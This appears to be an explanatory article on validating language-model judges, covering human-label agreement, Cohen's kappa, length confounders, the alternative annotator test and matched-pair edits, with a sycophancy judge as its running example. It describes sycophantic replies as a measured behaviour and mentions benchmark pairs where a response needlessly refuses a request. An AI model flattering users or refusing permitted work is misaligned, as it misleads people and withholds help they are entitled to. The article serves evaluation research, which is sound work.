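# Validating a language model as a grader: controls for length, temperature and confounders, and the use of judges from other model families

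## What is a language model judge, and when are its grades valid?

A language model judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that grades text in place of a person. Researchers give it grading instructions and a response from another model (the subject model), and it returns a label, a score or a choice between two responses. The practice is also called "LLM-as-a-judge" or "autograding". *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes its use for measuring how well models perform, training them and labelling data. Any error in the grades affects the conclusions about the subject model, so researchers have to test the judge too.

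Most judges work from a rubric. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government AI bodies, defines a rubric as a set of scoring levels, each with explicit criteria that a response must meet. *Skewed Score* (Magda Dubois, Harry Coppock and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an invented researcher who grades 100 answers on a ten-point scale. One question asks where statisticians chose to reinforce aircraft in the Second World War. "The areas with the least bullet holes" earns about three points. To earn nine or ten, the answer must explain that planes hit in those areas tended not to come back. Grading by hand takes too long, so the researcher gives a judge her rubric and a few graded examples. She then has to check whether its scores match hers and whether it favours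 long answers or models from its own family.

### Where the practice comes from

An open-ended question to a chatbot has many good answers, so counting the words a response shares with a reference answer is of little use for grading. People can grade the responses, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". Others had already tried using models as graders, but this was the first systematic study of the idea. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions, called MT-Bench, collected answers from six models, and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students.

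On the first turn, OpenAI's GPT-4 and a human picked the same winner in 85% of the votes that were not ties, and two humans did so in 81%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%, compared with the 33% expected from random voting. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two subject models were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart. The reported figure of "over 80%" therefore reflects the choice of models as well as the skill of the judge.

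Zheng and colleagues described several formats that are still standard. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This format is good for detecting small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs. In single-answer grading, the judge scores each response alone. This takes fewer judgments when there are many models, but absolute scores may shift when researchers change the judge model. Either format can include a reference solution. On a small set of mathematics questions, giving GPT-4 a reference solution reduced its grading failures from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20.

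The same study named three biases that later work has examined. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its position in the prompt. When the researchers swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers, which the researchers tested by padding answers with repeated list items. Self-enhancement bias is a judge's preference for its own answers. Some judges' win rates suggested this bias, but Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data, and that the differences were too small, to tell whether it was present.

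### Reliability and validity

Social scientists call the property that a measurement is supposed to capture, such as correctness or politeness, a construct. They also distinguish random error from systematic error, and Chehbouni and colleagues apply this distinction to judges. Random error makes repeated measurements of the same thing disagree, so a judge is reliable if it has little of it. Systematic error pushes grades away from the construct in a consistent direction. A judge with a lot of systematic error is not valid, even if its grades barely change when it repeats them.

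A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly reliable, but its grades would not be valid. Some real models have a milder form of this problem. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and found that two, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had repeat reliability of at least 0.95 but strong position bias. The share of wins going to the first slot differed from one half by 0.19 for Qwen 3 8B and by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge in the group. Averaging ten runs of the Qwen judge would make its bias easier to measure but would not remove it.

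A competent judge can also give invalid grades if it is asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a case in a system of cooperating AI agents. The study was meant to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but the judge marked any statement incompatible with the facts, so an agent that reported a teammate's mistake got a mark against it. Labels from three capable judges reproduced the error under the same scoring, so a better model would not have helped. The size of the error also varied with the condition under test, which biased the comparison rather than just adding noise.

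*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Jianlin Chen, Wenhui Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for validity. The verdict must stay the same after an edit that doesn't change the construct (invariance), and it must change after a small edit that does (construct sensitivity). Invariance alone is not enough, because a judge that labels every response "fine" is perfectly invariant.

### A running example: the sycophancy judge

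A language model is sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear instead of giving an honest assessment. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a subject model does this. She shows a judge each user's message with the model's reply and asks it to label the reply "sycophantic" or "not sycophantic".

The wording of that request implies a definition of the construct. *SyPS* (2026), a study of how prompts affect sycophancy, told a GPT-4 judge that a balanced or corrective reply is not sycophantic even if it expresses empathy. A reading of the cases where the judge and human annotators disagreed showed that the disagreements came largely from the difficulty of telling proper emotional support from flattery.

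Suppose that in this researcher's data the sycophantic replies also tend to be longer, because compliments and reassurance add length. Length is then a confounder, which is a feature other than the construct that differs between the responses and can affect the grade. If the judge labels long replies "sycophantic", its labels will often be right, but the researcher can't tell from any single label whether the judge based it on sycophancy or length.

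Sycophantic responses are longer in the example by assumption, but they can be shorter in real data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, Reddit users had found the poster at fault. Responses that a judge labelled as endorsing the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for model and prompt. Because the labels came from a judge, this difference could mean either that endorsements were shorter or that the judge tended to label shorter responses as endorsements. Anyone using a sycophancy judge therefore has to measure the direction of the length confounder in their own data.

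### Counting a judge's errors

Researchers check a judge by comparing its labels with those people have already given to the same responses. The true positive rate is how often the judge correctly labels responses that have the property being judged, and the true negative rate is how often it correctly labels responses that don't.

Take 1,000 responses of which people call 100 sycophantic, and a useless judge that always answers "absent". It agrees with people on 900 responses, or 90%. Its true negative rate is 100% and its true positive rate is zero. Cohen's kappa exposes the problem in one number by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

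κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. People say "absent" 90% of the time and the judge says it 100% of the time, so by chance they would agree on "absent" in 0.9 × 1.0 = 90% of cases and on "present" in 0.1 × 0 = 0%. Observed agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

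Raw agreement and kappa can differ widely in practice. Norman and colleagues calculate that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, which their agreement figure leaves out. With two evenly split labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports a higher kappa, 0.63, from lower raw agreement for a sycophancy judge. The judge, GPT-4o, matched the majority label of three annotators on 81.5% of 300 responses, while the annotators agreed with one another 75.2% of the time.

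Kappa has a weakness of its own, because it shifts with how common the property is. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 clean responses. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B has the higher raw agreement (about 90% against 85%), and a kappa worked out from the same counts favours it as well, 0.42 to 0.38. Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A all the same. Their reason is a short piece of algebra about comparing two subject models:

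measured difference = (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1) × true difference

The factor in brackets is 0.61 for Judge A and 0.49 for Judge B. If one model really breaks the rule 10 percentage points more often than another, Judge A's grades will show a gap of about 6 points and Judge B's about 5.

The algebra assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on both subject models, and a confounder breaks that assumption. For example, a "judge" that only counts words could label every long reply "sycophantic". If 80 of the 100 sycophantic replies in the earlier set of 1,000 are long, and 180 of the 900 others, this judge has true positive and true negative rates of 80% each and a kappa of 0.35, even though it measures only length. If a second model flatters users exactly as often but writes more, so that 40% of its honest replies are long, the measured rate of sycophancy rises from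 26% to 44%, although the true rate is 10% for both models.

### Temperature, model family and judge configuration

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by assigning probabilities to candidates and choosing one. Temperature controls how random that choice is. At zero, the model takes the most likely candidate; higher settings make the others more likely to be chosen. A study involves two temperatures, since the subject model's setting affects the text that the judge sees and the judge's setting affects the grade. NAAIMES warns that some variation in output remains even at zero, for instance because of the way a provider batches requests together.

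A model family is a set of models from one developer with a shared lineage, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. A cross-family judge belongs to a different family than the model it grades. In *The Granularity Gap*, an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, Keough (2026) first used Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview to grade eight Gemini variants, including itself, and then added judges from other developers as a check.

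A judge's configuration is everything that determines its grades: the model and its version, the prompt and rubric, the temperature and other decoding settings, and the code that turns the output into a score. In the documentation checklist *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to report these details and the date they accessed the model. Validation applies to the whole configuration, so a new prompt or model version needs a new check. Configurations can also change unnoticed. In Keough's audit, one script was set to fall back on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning switched off, whenever the main judge's quota ran out. Another script named a third Gemini model as judge, and no log recorded which model had graded which response. Keough searched the scores for a sudden shift and found none, but considers this weak evidence that the judge stayed the same.

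A label of "sycophantic" can thus have several causes besides sycophancy. Each control in common use addresses a different one.

| Control | Rival explanation of the grade | In the sycophancy example |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | The judge applies a different concept from the one people have in mind | It counts ordinary sympathy as flattery |
| Matched response pairs | The responses differ in other ways besides the construct | The sycophantic replies mostly answer more emotional messages |
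| Injected confounders | An irrelevant feature moves the grade by itself | Adding headings to an honest reply flips its label |
| Length controls | The grade follows the word count | A wordier model looks more sycophantic |
| Temperature controls and repeated runs | The grade is an accident of one random draw | A second run gives the opposite label |
| Cross-family judges | The grade depends on kinship between judge and subject model | A Gemini judge is lenient towards flattery in Gemini's own style |

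## What does agreement with human labels show?

Researchers usually validate a judge by treating it as one more annotator, as *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes, and measuring how often its labels match people's. For the sycophancy judge, the researcher might set aside 300 replies that she did not look at while writing the judge's prompt, have at least two people label each reply, and compare their labels with the judge's.

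Human annotators should not see the judge's answers before they label. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* of a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people trust a model's labels and approve them without much checking. High agreement then reflects their trust in the judge. In Chen and colleagues' study of scientific claims, annotators compared two versions of a sentence in random order, without knowing which was the original or what any model had answered. They also had to quote the words that went beyond the evidence, so that a reader could see why two annotators disagreed.

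*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, includes a typical validation. Its judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, marked answers right or wrong against a reference. People labelled 300 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with a third annotator settling disagreements, and the judge matched their labels on 278 (92.67%). This is good evidence about the judge's grading of GPT-5.2, but weaker evidence about comparisons with other models, because all 300 answers came from one model. Dietz and colleagues raise a similar concern that researchers validate judges on existing systems and then rely on them to rank newer ones, which may write quite differently.

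### The human ceiling

An agreement figure means little unless we know how often people agree with each other. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) puts the limit on accuracy for several older human preference datasets at 60% to 70%, because the annotators disagreed so often. People can also contradict themselves. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang et al., 2025) reports that on complex tasks, human verdicts were inconsistent for about a third of answer pairs when the order of the answers changed. The best judges in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

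A judge can score above the agreement rate between people, often called the "human ceiling", without being better than a person. The GPT-4o sycophancy judge agreed with the majority label more often (81.5%) than the three annotators agreed with one another (75.2%), but these figures are not directly comparable because a majority vote contains less random error than one person's label. If each annotator picks the right one of two labels 85.5% of the time, with independent errors, two annotators will agree on about 75.2% of responses, and the majority of three will be right on about 94%. A fourth annotator of the same skill would match that majority on about 81.5% of responses, so under these assumptions GPT-4o did about as well as one more annotator would.

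Measured agreement also depends on the choice of statistic. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges on 1,994 items, each with three human annotations. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human scores, but only 27 also passed a check based on Cohen's kappa. The correlation threshold is easier to pass because a judge that scores every response one point higher than people do still correlates perfectly with them. The mean kappa between people was 0.801, compared with 0.806 for GPT-4.5 and 0.768 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The study classed both models as human-like.

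Rankings of whole systems can hide even more disagreement. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of conversational systems in which automatic metrics ranked the systems exactly as people did, while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. This disagreement may be acceptable to a researcher who only wants to know which of two models is more sycophantic, but not to one who wants to pick out the sycophantic replies for further study.

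### Why each class needs its own error rate

The 22 mismatches in *AMA-Bench* could be wrong answers that the judge passed, which raise a model's score, or right answers that it failed, which lower it. The 92.67% agreement rate combines both kinds of error, so readers need a confusion matrix, which counts each combination of human label and judge label, to see whether the judge's errors raise or lower scores overall.

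Kappa cannot replace these counts. In one group of 55 sentence pairs, where the edits only made the wording more formal, Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed 97.6% of the time, but kappa was 0.32 because nearly every label was the same. Chen and colleagues therefore used raw agreement to decide whether people could label a type of edit reliably.

A judge's true positive rate is hard to measure precisely when the behaviour is rare. If 10% of replies are sycophantic, a random sample of 300 contains about 30 sycophantic ones. If the judge catches 24 of 30, its measured true positive rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. Its true negative rate is much more certain because it is based on about 270 replies. The researcher can add more sycophantic replies to the sample, but if she looks for them only among replies the judge has flagged, she will leave out the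 ones it misses and overestimate its true positive rate.

### The alternative annotator test

No measure of agreement has a generally accepted threshold for deciding that a judge is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer. At least three people label about 50 to 100 responses. The researcher then leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the judge or that person agrees more closely with the others.

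Suppose Ana and Ben label a reply "sycophantic", Carla labels it "not sycophantic", and the judge sides with Ana and Ben. With Carla left out, the judge matches both of the remaining people and Carla matches neither, so the judge wins. With Ana left out, the judge and Ana each match Ben but not Carla. This is a tie, and it counts for both. Over the whole sample, the researcher obtains two shares for each person: how often the judge did at least as well as that person, and how often the person did at least as well as the judge. The judge beats the person if

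judge's share > person's share − ε

The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's result against each annotator could be due to chance, with a correction for making several comparisons. If the judge beats at least half of the annotators, the researcher can justify using it in place of a human annotator.

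Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten data sets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some type of prompt, and no model passed on the tenth, MT-Bench. GPT-4o matched the majority of experts on 68% of MT-Bench items, while the experts agreed with each other on 66%, so a simple comparison would have suggested that it judged as well as the experts. But a judge fails the test unless there is enough evidence that it should pass, and MT-Bench had only 120 items.

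One of the data sets covers the quality of the emotional support that language models give to queer young people, which matters for safety. Four experts labelled 880 items and agreed on 69% of them, for a kappa of 0.53. GPT-4o matched their majority label on 63% and beat three of the four experts. GPT-4o mini also passed, and the other four models failed. Results differed greatly between the ten aspects of support that the experts rated. All six models passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four other aspects, and the failures often involved emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

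The prompt also had a large effect on this data set. On samples of 100 items with three annotators, adding four worked examples cut the average share of annotators that GPT-4o beat from 0.55 to 0.03. The same change raised the share for Gemini 1.5 Flash from 0.02 to 0.61. A pass therefore applies only to the judge configuration tested.

Passing is also a weaker result than it sounds. With ε at 0.2, a judge can beat an expert even if the judge does at least as well as the expert on only 75% of items and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 90%. Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal judge under their test always returns the majority vote. If most annotators mistake long replies for flattery, a judge that makes the same mistake will do well.

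### When several labels are defensible

A majority vote assumes that each response has one right label. Suppose a user asks whether they handled a breakup well, and the model replies, "You did everything you could." A single rater might reasonably label this as either reassurance or flattery. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement between raters because one rater may find several labels acceptable.

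Most validations make raters choose one label anyway. Suppose people and the judge would all accept either label for the breakup reply, but people tend to choose "not sycophantic" and the judge tends to choose "sycophantic". The validation will then record a disagreement that comes only from the forced choice. Agreement can also mislead, because ten votes for "not sycophantic" could come from ten people who considered no other label reasonable or from ten who found both acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish these cases unless the instructions tell raters how to choose when both labels seem acceptable.

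Their alternative is to have raters mark every label that could reasonably apply, which they call a response set. For each reply, the researcher calculates the share of people whose set includes "sycophantic" and the share of repeated judge runs whose set includes it. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the squared difference is 0.04, and the average squared difference over all replies measures how far the judge's labels are from people's. Users of the judge can then choose a threshold that suits their purpose. For example, a strict content filter might block a response when as few as 30% of raters would accept the label "toxic".

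Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement could yield one up to 31% worse than choosing by response sets. They had no response sets from people for these tasks, so this maximum depends on a simulation in which they varied how people might settle ambiguous cases over the range they had measured in the judges. That range was wide, which supports the concern that judges and people settle such cases differently, but the actual loss on a given task could be much smaller.

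The simplest remedy Guerdan and colleagues recommend is to write better instructions, for instance by adding a "maybe" option for cases where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. *SyPS* settles one such ambiguity in advance with its rule that a balanced reply is not sycophantic even if it expresses empathy. Where forced-choice labels already exist, collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 responses recovered most of the benefit in the simulations. If that is impossible, Guerdan and colleagues suggest comparing the full spread of human and judge labels on each response instead of the most common label.

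### Can surface features predict the labels?

All these procedures use the human labels as the standard. Chen and colleagues object that a judge may reproduce a set of labels without detecting the construct at all.

Suppose the researcher instructs a model to flatter users in half of its replies, and labels each reply by the instruction that produced it. If the instruction also makes the replies longer, a program that only counts words will match most of the labels. The labels may all be correct, but high agreement with them would not be evidence that a judge detects sycophancy rather than length. Chen and colleagues tested a data set of their own whose labels similarly depended on how the text was produced. A predictor that saw only surface features picked the preferred response in 99.6% of pairs.

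They propose to measure the problem with a quantity called validation power:

validation power = human ceiling − best agreement reached by a surface-only predictor

Both terms are corrected for chance. The surface-only predictors are simple statistical models that use only the text of the responses. One uses length alone, another uses ten counts and rates for features such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and a third uses short sequences of characters. Each trains on part of the labels and predicts the rest. If people reach 85% agreement and a judge scores 82%, that score is weak evidence that the judge tracks the construct when the best predictor reaches 80%, but much stronger evidence when the best predictor reaches only 52%.

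Chen and colleagues measured the surface predictor's score on several public label sets. RewardBench, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) and *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) test reward models, which score responses during the training of other models. *RewardBench 2* is the successor to RewardBench and was built largely from new human prompts. The table gives the results for the sets that contain pairs.

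| Label set | Pairs | Labels predicted from surface features, in pairs | The same, corrected for chance | Single responses, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 62.4% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| RewardBench 2 | 5,926 | 62.4% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| RM-Bench | 3,981 | 54.7% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 2,575 | 67.4% | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. Malik and colleagues report that reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, yet the surface predictor predicts the labels equally well on both.

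Chen and colleagues argue that testing responses one at a time can hide the problem. For example, the preferred response might have 120 words and the other 150 in one pair, and 400 and 500 in a second pair. No length cutoff separates the preferred responses from the others, but choosing the shorter response gets both pairs right. A judge that compares paired responses can exploit this pattern, so researchers should test the labels in the format the judge will see.

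The published figures support this argument less strongly than Chen and colleagues suggest. They compare single-response scores of 0.07 to 0.30, which look low, with paired scores of 55% to 67%, but only the single-response scores are corrected for chance. When both are put on the same scale, the surface predictor does slightly better on pairs than on single responses for MT-Bench and RewardBench 2, and worse on pairs for RewardBench and RM-Bench.

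One reason not to discount a judge's agreement by the full amount is that the surface predictor learns from the labels of the set it is tested on, while a judge normally sees few or none of them. In the two cases where Chen and colleagues could train the predictor on one set and test it on another, its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.16 and 0.11. Much of what the predictor learns is therefore specific to one label set and unavailable to an ordinary judge. General cues, such as length, are a more serious threat because a judge can use them without seeing the labels.

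### Two attempts to control for length

According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench tried to rule out a bias towards long responses by requiring that the correct response be no longer than the incorrect one. In the released data, the correct response is longer in 40.3% of pairs, so the rule cannot have applied to the whole set. Choosing the shorter response gives the right answer in the other 59.7%. The control therefore reversed the length signal instead of removing it, and a model that simply prefers shorter responses will score above chance, while one that prefers longer responses will score below it.

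The length rule may not be the only cause. In 490 of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, the correct response refuses a harmful request, and refusals are often short. Another 250 pairs have the opposite effect, because the correct response answers a request that the other response unnecessarily refuses. Reporting length separately for each group would show how much each contributes.

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench from a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt, mostly from the same model, GPT-4o. They produced each response in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The styles match in three, the correct response has the more elaborate style in three, and the incorrect response does in the other three. A model that always chooses the more elaborate style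 therefore gets half of the six mismatched comparisons right, which is no better than guessing.

In one example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct explanation that mentions quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer. Across the benchmark, one of the leading reward models of 2024 was right only 46.6% of the time when the incorrect response had the more elaborate style.

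Chen and colleagues attribute RM-Bench's low figure of 54.7% to the crossing of styles. However, their audit used 3,981 pairs, exactly three for each of the benchmark's 1,327 prompts, which suggests that they tested only the pairs with matching styles. If so, the low figure comes from matching the source and style of the two responses. Some difference in length remained even with this matching. In the chat questions, for instance, the detailed plain-text responses averaged 351 tokens when correct and 406 when incorrect.

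### Do the MT-Bench votes leak, or do people prefer length?

The MT-Bench result is the hardest to interpret. Its labels are votes by people who read the answers, so Chen and colleagues expected them to be harder to predict from surface features than labels that depend on how a response was produced. Instead, they were the easiest to predict of the public sets, at 67.4%.

One explanation is that length and formatting predict the labels. The answers came from six models of very different strength, each with its own habits in both. A predictor could learn to recognise the stronger models by these habits and pick their answers without assessing the content. Agreement with the human votes would then be weak evidence that a judge assesses quality, even if the votes themselves are sound judgments of it.

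The other explanation is that people prefer longer answers. In that case the votes accurately record human preference, and a judge that favours length is reproducing part of what it was asked to predict. Such a judge would still be bad at grading correctness or honesty. Chen and colleagues say their data cannot separate the two explanations, and both could be partly true.

Surface features do not account for all of the agreement that Zheng and colleagues found between GPT-4 and people. The surface predictor's 67.4% is about halfway between chance and GPT-4's 85% on votes without ties, although the two studies may not have used exactly the same votes. Testing whether people reward length itself would require votes on answers that differ only in length.

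## How do matched response pairs test a judge?

A matched pair is two responses made as alike as possible except in one chosen respect, such as length. If a judge grades the two differently, the chosen difference is the likely cause. Matched pairs also make the task easier for human annotators, who only have to say whether that difference should matter.

Suppose a user shares a business plan, and the subject model replies honestly that the plan leaves out the cost of staff. The researcher can build three kinds of pair from this reply to test her sycophancy judge:

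- An identical pair contains the same reply twice. Any preference between the two is an error.
- A neutral pair contains the reply and a version with an irrelevant change, such as two sentences in a different order. The verdict should stay the same.
- A construct pair contains the reply and a version with a small change that matters, such as praise for the budget in place of the warning about staff costs. The verdict should change.

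### Identical responses

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) measured a judge's preference between two identical texts. They call this preference dark current, after the small signal a light sensor produces even in complete darkness. They took 102 questions from RewardBench 2, each with a better and a worse answer of similar length. The judge compared the better answer with itself, and also with the worse answer in both orders. It could pick either answer or declare a tie.

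The judges were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B, each with two prompts. The neutral prompt asked for the better answer and allowed a tie if the two were about equally good. The strict prompt told the judge to pick an answer only if it had "a material quality advantage" and otherwise to declare a tie. Usami and colleagues decided in advance that a judge would count as useful only if the lower 95% confidence bound on how often it chose the better answer was at least 75%, with ties counted as failures.

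| Judge | Prompt | Preferences between identical texts | Better answer chosen | Lower bound | Ties in 204 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% | 67 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% | 14 |

Neither judge preferred one of two identical texts, but a judge that always declared a tie would do the same. On the comparisons that had a better answer, both judges met the threshold with the neutral prompt and missed it with the strict one. Qwen3.6-35B missed by only half a percentage point, which is too little to show that it is useless. Qwen2.5-32B missed by a wide margin because it declared so many ties. Its wrong choices also fell from 35 to 16, so the strict prompt might still suit someone who would rather have no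 answer than a wrong one.

Usami and colleagues also found the opposite combination when they ran the same questions on other judges. With the neutral prompt, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b met the usefulness threshold but preferred one of two identical texts in 2 of 102 cases. That is below their limit of 5%, but 102 pairs are too few to rule out a true rate of 6%. Even 0 in 102 would be compatible with a rate of up to 2.9%. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) used only ten responses per test on three of its four benchmarks, partly to limit cost. A judge that passes all ten could still fail up to 26% of the time.

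A judge can do well on average but poorly on one type of question. On 485 further questions, Qwen3.5-35B with the strict prompt passed both tests and chose the better answer in 80% of comparisons. On questions that required following precise instructions, it chose the better answer in only 38%.

The measured error rate also depends on which identical texts are used. In a smaller experiment by Usami and colleagues, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of ordinary text but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of empty or blank texts. The pooled error rate is 67%, although the judge made no errors on the kind of text it would normally see.

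If a judge scores one response at a time, the equivalent test is to submit the same response repeatedly. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge sometimes gives different verdicts on an identical prompt, so a change of verdict after an edit may be noise. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, therefore run the judge several times on the unedited material first. A judge that is consistent across repeated runs can still be sensitive to edits. When Google's small Gemma 3 4B compared answers from web-search agents, it changed its verdict in less than 0.5% of repeated runs, but in 14% to 16% of cases after edits that kept the meaning.

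### Invariance and construct sensitivity

Neutral pairs and construct pairs each yield a rate. Chen and colleagues define them as follows, where J(x) is the judge's verdict on a response x and T(x) is the edited version:

S (invariance) = probability that J(T(x)) = J(x), when T is a neutral edit

R (construct sensitivity) = probability that J(T(x)) ≠ J(x), when T is a construct edit

If the sycophancy judge keeps its verdict on 94 of 100 neutral pairs and changes it on 60 of 100 construct pairs, S is 0.94 and R is 0.60. R is meaningful only if the edit changes the correct label. Adding a compliment to a reply that is already sycophantic makes it worse, but the correct label is still "sycophantic". For the same reason, Hassell and colleagues make a response worse only if the judge has not already given it the lowest grade. They don't use such edits in pairwise comparison, because a slightly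 worsened answer may still be better than the other answer.

Neither rate is enough by itself. A judge that always gives the same label has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging the two rates gives both useless judges 0.5.

The useful comparison is between R and 1 − S, the rate at which the verdict changes after edits that shouldn't matter. If the two are equal, the judge doesn't distinguish edits that matter from edits that don't. The difference between them is

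R − (1 − S) = S + R − 1

This has the same form as the factor in Collot and colleagues' formula, with S and R in place of the true negative and true positive rates. Chen and colleagues insist on reporting both S and R because different pairs of values can give the same result. A judge with S = 0.95 and R = 0.50 gets the same 0.45 as one with S = 0.65 and R = 0.80, but the first raises fewer false alarms and the second misses fewer real changes.

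A judge with a high detection rate may also raise many false alarms. *C2-Faith* (2026) planted errors in written chains of reasoning and asked three judges to find them. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest detection rate, but it also reported errors in 29.6% of the unaltered chains. After accounting for false alarms, OpenAI's o4-mini was better at telling altered chains from unaltered ones.

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested judges with both neutral and harmful edits, although Chen and colleagues wrote two years later that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured construct sensitivity in judges before. The 2024 test set held 2,400 edited answers, 516 of them neutral. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the harmful edits, and students checked each one by hand. Some of the neutral edits were attempts at harmful edits that the students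 judged harmless, and the rest were paraphrases by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Their results show that a prompt can improve one rate at the expense of the other. When asked only for an explanation and a score, GPT-4-Turbo kept its score after 71% of the neutral edits and changed it after 46% of the edits that introduced factual errors. With a detailed rubric, it kept its score after 96% of the neutral edits but changed it after only 27% of the factual errors. A researcher who tested only neutral edits would have concluded that the rubric improved the judge. In some cases the judge mentioned the error in its explanation but didn't change the score.

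### Do judges notice when a claim goes too far?

The main study by Chen and colleagues, from August 2026, tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. One of their examples is "The method may improve performance in this basin". A scope edit makes the claim cover more cases, for instance by changing "this basin" to "all basins". A strength edit makes the claim more certain without changing its scope, for instance by deleting "may". Neutral edits changed the formatting, the level of formality or the order of the clauses.

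One model wrote the edits, and a model from a second family checked that the facts were the same and that only the intended aspect had changed. Three people then compared the versions and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence supported. An edit counted only if at least two of the three gave the answer it was designed to produce. This left 246 construct pairs and 96 neutral pairs out of 478 annotated pairs. The judges came from other model families, so no family graded its own work.

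The human decision was essential. In an earlier version, the checking model had to confirm that each edit strengthened the claim. It rejected all 12 strength edits, and each time its output identified the change but described it as unimportant. A test built only from edits that a model recognizes as strengthening the claim would make judges look more sensitive than they are.

Chen and colleagues also had to account for the trade-off between S and R. They asked each judge for a graded score, which they converted into a verdict using a cut-off. A lower cut-off makes a judge react to more edits of every kind, so comparing R at each judge's default setting would mean little. They therefore picked a cut-off for each judge that kept S at 0.90 or above.

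| Judge | S | R | R for scope edits | R for strength edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
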